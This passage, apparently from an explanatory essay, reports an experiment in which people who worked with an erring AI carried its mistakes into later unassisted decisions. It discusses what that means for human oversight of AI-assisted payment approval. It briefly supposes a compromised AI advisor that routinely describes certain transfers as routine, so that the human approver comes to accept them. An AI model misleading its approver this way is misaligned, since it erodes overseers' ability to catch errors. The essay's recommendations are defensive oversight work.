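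Vicente and Matute's third experiment gives firmer evidence that working with AI can affect later decisions, though only over a few minutes. After the 60 samples, everyone classified 25 more without help. On the kind of sample that the AI had got wrong, people who had worked with it and read no warning misclassified 24%, compared with 6% for people who had never had its help. The unwarned group had apparently picked up the AI's mistake. People who had read the warning misclassified 15%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning gave some protection, because this group did not differ significantly from people who had worked alone. But it did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so the experiment does not settle whether the warning helped.

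This carry-over is a problem for any safeguard that relies on the approver's own judgement. If a compromised advisor always describes a certain kind of transfer as routine, the approver may come to regard it as routine too. Asking the approver to decide before seeing the advice would then protect less than it did at first.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee AI systems regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that employers rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. The clerk who approves payments could reconcile a few invoices by hand each week and compare the results with the system's. This would keep the clerk in practice and provide some direct evidence of how often the system is wrong.
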